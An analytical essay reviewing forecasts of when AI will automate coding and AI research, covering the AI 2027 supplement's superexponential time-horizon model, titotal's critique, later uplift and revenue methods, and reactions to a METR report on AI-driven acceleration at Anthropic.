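*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI could take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. A supplement, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, defined as an AI that does an AI researcher's programming thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply.

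The simpler of the supplement's two methods took METR's 80% time horizon, then about 15 minutes, and projected its growth until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. The model added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, then moved the date earlier to allow for AI speeding up its own development. Repeating the calculation many times with slightly different inputs gave a spread of dates.

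Those dates depended on how the horizon would grow. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave roughly 40% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and roughly 40% to superexponential growth. Infinitely many curves are superexponential, meaning they grow faster than exponentially. In the one they used, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

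Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the model's central estimate. The next takes 4.05 months, the one after that 3.65, and so on. Write T for the first doubling time and S for the time all the doublings take together:

S = T + 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.729T + …

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, T, so the sum S satisfies 0.9S = S − T, and S = 10T. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, ten times the first doubling time.

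| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 working months | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 130 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 135 | 43.1 |

The horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, and after that the formula stops giving meaningful values. A computational physicist who writes as titotal entered 2030 and got the complex number −2,542 − 11,372i. This doesn't invalidate the model, because it stops using the curve once the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Titotal also allowed that someone could defend the curve as an approximation over a short period.

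More importantly, the starting and target horizons have little effect on the forecast date. Lifland's target of ten years is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's month and a half, but if each doubling takes less time than the last, the horizon reaches it only about eight months later. With a constant doubling time, the gap would be more than two years.

A Reddit commenter changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median was 2035, presumably because the simulations with slower growth took much longer, but that is still remarkably early for an AI whose starting horizon is 60 billion times shorter. In the table's example, the same change would delay a ten-year horizon by about eight months if doubling times shrink, and by more than 13 years if they stay constant.

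So the superexponential half of the model also hardly responded to what AI could currently do, though it gave an early date. This is close to the fault the commenter had found in late forecasts. The early date did depend on how fast the horizon was doubling, since a first doubling time of nine months would move the infinite point to 90 months.

### The reasons for the curve

Lifland and Jurkovic gave four reasons to think growth might be superexponential, and titotal judged all four weak in a long critique published in 2025.

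One reason was that AI companies had started releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, a shrinking delay makes progress look faster to the public than it is, which is a reason to expect slower growth. Lifland agreed to remove this reason.

Another was that longer tasks may need few extra skills. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each step is roughly six doublings, and cutting the doubling time by 10% six times leaves 53% of it, so the guess fits the 10% figure. But nobody had measured the relative difficulty of the two steps. titotal thought the opposite was more likely for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

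The only reason based on data was that time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months since 2019. That is evidence against steady growth at the old rate. It doesn't favour the superexponential curve over a switch to a faster steady rate, or over a one-time gain from training models to act as agents, because all three would have produced similar figures.

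Lastly, AGI should be able to do tasks of any length that people can do, so its horizon may have to become infinite. The supplement itself expressed doubt about this. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so METR's method would give even a human a finite horizon.

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, which had only 11 points. Both were superexponential and both fitted closely. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With different excuses for ignoring particular points, titotal could draw six curves that put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never.

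These reasons justify some probability for faster-than-exponential growth. But giving all of that probability to one curve, with the 10% fixed in every simulation, privileged a hypothesis, because many other curves fit the data as well. Lifland later let the 10% vary.

Growth since then doesn't yet show which curve was better. Going from 15 minutes to three hours takes 3.6 doublings, which would take 14 months if doubling times shrink and 16 if they stay constant. AI reached an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026, at least as soon as either curve implied, but the two curves differed by only about two months at that point.

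titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was moving about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same supplement, was 3–30%. Since this help brought every simulated date forward, even the curves labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially.

### Lifland's replies

Lifland, replying for Kokotajlo as well, accepted several of the criticisms and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. One criticism concerned a graph the team had shared online, which showed new AI models falling close to a superexponential curve that the simulations hadn't produced. Lifland apologised for the graph.

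He didn't accept that the main conclusion was wrong. He agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought the general argument got stronger at long horizons, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. By his calculation, someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model would still give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. His revised model, with medians in 2029 and 2030, gave about 25–40%.

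The supplement's other method started from the date when AI would reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up estimated that date by fitting a curve to past scores, but titotal found that the simulations used the forecasters' own guesses instead. Lifland defended the guesses, saying the fit had informed them. In titotal's alternative fit, scores had nearly stopped rising. Lifland reasonably objected that people had already written solutions that scored about twice as high as that fit's ceiling.

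The scenario's title made 2027 look like the team's central forecast, but none of its authors had 2027 as their median, as titotal acknowledged. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still give it only a 20% chance.

One reader saw a further problem with writing a scenario by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next. Delays tend to add more time than lucky breaks save. If each of five steps will most likely take six months but takes nine on average, the scenario will last two and a half years, while the real process will take nearly four on average.

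Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available and invited others to do better. That is a fair reply to anyone who needs a number to plan with, but being better than its rivals doesn't make a model probable. Another reader accepted *AI 2027* as an argument against dismissing 2027 out of hand, but not as a reason for people to move most of their money and effort into preparing for that year. The original model had enough evidence for the first conclusion but not for the second, which requires more.

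### From time horizons to coding speed

In December 2025 the team, by then called the AI Futures Project, published a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The change came from modelling choices, not from a slowdown in AI, and it was larger than most of the changes the team has since made in response to news about AI.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked the scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

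In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. Kokotajlo and colleagues had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, switched to a new version of METR's data, and added three recently tested models. Kokotajlo had also cut the required horizon from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that cut makes his median about six months earlier, roughly a third of the total change.

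By August the team no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what horizon automated coding would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also wrote that disagreements about superexponential growth could lead to vastly different predictions. titotal had made much the same complaint a year earlier.

Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that automated coding would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts automated coding in May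 2028.

This answer depends on present evidence. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered an underestimate because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4.

| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
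| 4 | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

Unlike the old curve, this one can't reach infinity by a fixed date, and a better measurement of today's uplift would move the forecast by months or years. The doubling time is less certain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly because the last survey covered an unusually strong model and partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt.

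The team's other new measure was revenue. A leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The team extended that trend to the revenue they guessed a company would have once it had automated coding.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from uplift, revenue and time horizons, and he took this as a reason for a little more confidence. The agreement is some evidence, but he chose the inputs for all three. The team admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results while choosing.

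The three forecasters disagreed even though they used the same model and data. If companies went as fast as technically possible, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The evidence that changed these forecasts most was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic had invited the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that METR accepts no payment for such work.

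METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

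Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

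Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion is still evidence for people who haven't seen the data, as an expert witness's opinion is. But they have to judge it by how often METR would reach such a conclusion if it were false.

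Lifland and colleagues calculated from the report that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which added to the normal rate of 1 gives about 1.7. The same calculation with METR's 1.4 gives about 1.3.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given a probability of under 4% to a figure of 1.7 or more by November. A result can multiply a hypothesis's probability by at most one divided by the probability the result had beforehand, so a 4% result allows up to a 25-fold increase. A large change in the team's dates was therefore legitimate in principle.

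### Filtering the simulations

The AI Futures Model runs many simulated histories, each with its own settings for factors such as how quickly AI gets better at research. To take account of METR's report, the team kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those histories, the median arrival date for AI able to replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027, three months later.

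This is ordinary Bayesian updating done by computer. The computer keeps the histories that fit the evidence, and settings that rarely produce a 1.7 lose most of their weight.

The team also tried several simpler calculations, most of which ignore further acceleration. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | AI able to replace the best AI researchers |
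|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Software uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date, and we have good reason to trust it least. Filtering on a speed-up of 1.7 treats METR's estimate as an exact measurement. Suppose the true speed-up is either about 1.2 or about 1.7, and a forecaster initially gives 1.7 a 4% probability. If METR would be five times as likely to publish such a report when the true speed-up is 1.7, that probability rises only to 17%. To reach 50%, METR would have to be about 24 times as likely to publish it.

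In Kokotajlo's version, at most one in 25 histories had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, and most of those had been accelerating very sharply. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of those histories.

A result to which a model gave such a low probability may mean that the model is wrong, in which case adjusting its settings isn't enough. The team recognized this and looked for the fault, but reached no strong conclusions. Their final forecasts relied on judgment as well as the filter. They expected AI that could replace the best researchers to arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all mental work would arrive before 2028.

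Most of the methods in the table depend on data from one company over one year, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or AECI overstates the recent gains, several of the dates will be too early.

### Overdue updates and oversized ones

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the reactions surprised him more than the findings did. He changed his own views only slightly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of acceleration for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

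On this view, much of the information behind the under-4% surprise was already public by late September. A forecaster who believed the 1.5 then would have learned little from a 1.7 in November. One who distrusted a company's claim about itself had a better excuse for waiting for METR's report, which came from outsiders with access to the data. So whether the November revisions were late depends on how reliable Anthropic's own statements should have seemed.

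Mowshowitz also worried that some people had gone too far and now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed development and AI still wasn't close to being able to take over AI research by the end of 2028. He warned that small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when things happen. He thought a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 was as bad as one that assumes they can't happen then.

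Others questioned the trend itself. Anthropic's released models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, and then continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz thought the unreleased models in METR's graph ruled that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph in several ways and agreed that a jump alone didn't fit, but found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted quite well. A forecast that extends a line through the jump assumes that such gains will keep coming at the same rate, but a company can move to a larger kind of model only now and then.

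Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew uneasy about the conclusions people were drawing from them. He suspected that more compute for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause. If Tadepalli is right, less of the acceleration came from AI, and less of it will feed back into further progress.

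He also argued that the report concerns the automation of AI research and offers no evidence about the next step, from AI that excels at research to AI that outdoes experts at everything. People with long timelines usually doubt that step because they think obstacles such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields outside AI research will hold AI back. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, found the report significant but noted that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the findings extend to messier work.

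Suppose two people both raise their probability of automated AI research in 2027 from 20% to 60% after reading METR's report. One thinks that automated research would have a 70% chance of leading to AI better than experts at everything by the end of that year, and the other thinks 10%. The first person's probability of that outcome rises from 14% to 42%, and the second's from 2% to 6%. Both have tripled their estimates, as they should, but they now disagree by 36 percentage points instead of 12. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 35–65% depends on a high probability for the second step, and METR's report can't be evidence for that.

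The report does bear on one part of that step. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asked whether AI that improves AI would keep accelerating even if computing power stopped growing. Some economists had argued that extra research labour would achieve little because researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson thought a doubling of speed, mostly from extra labour, refuted the strong versions of that view. He changed his timelines a lot but his probability of runaway acceleration only moderately, because the shortage could still limit progress later, and he had always found that version of the economists' view the most plausible.
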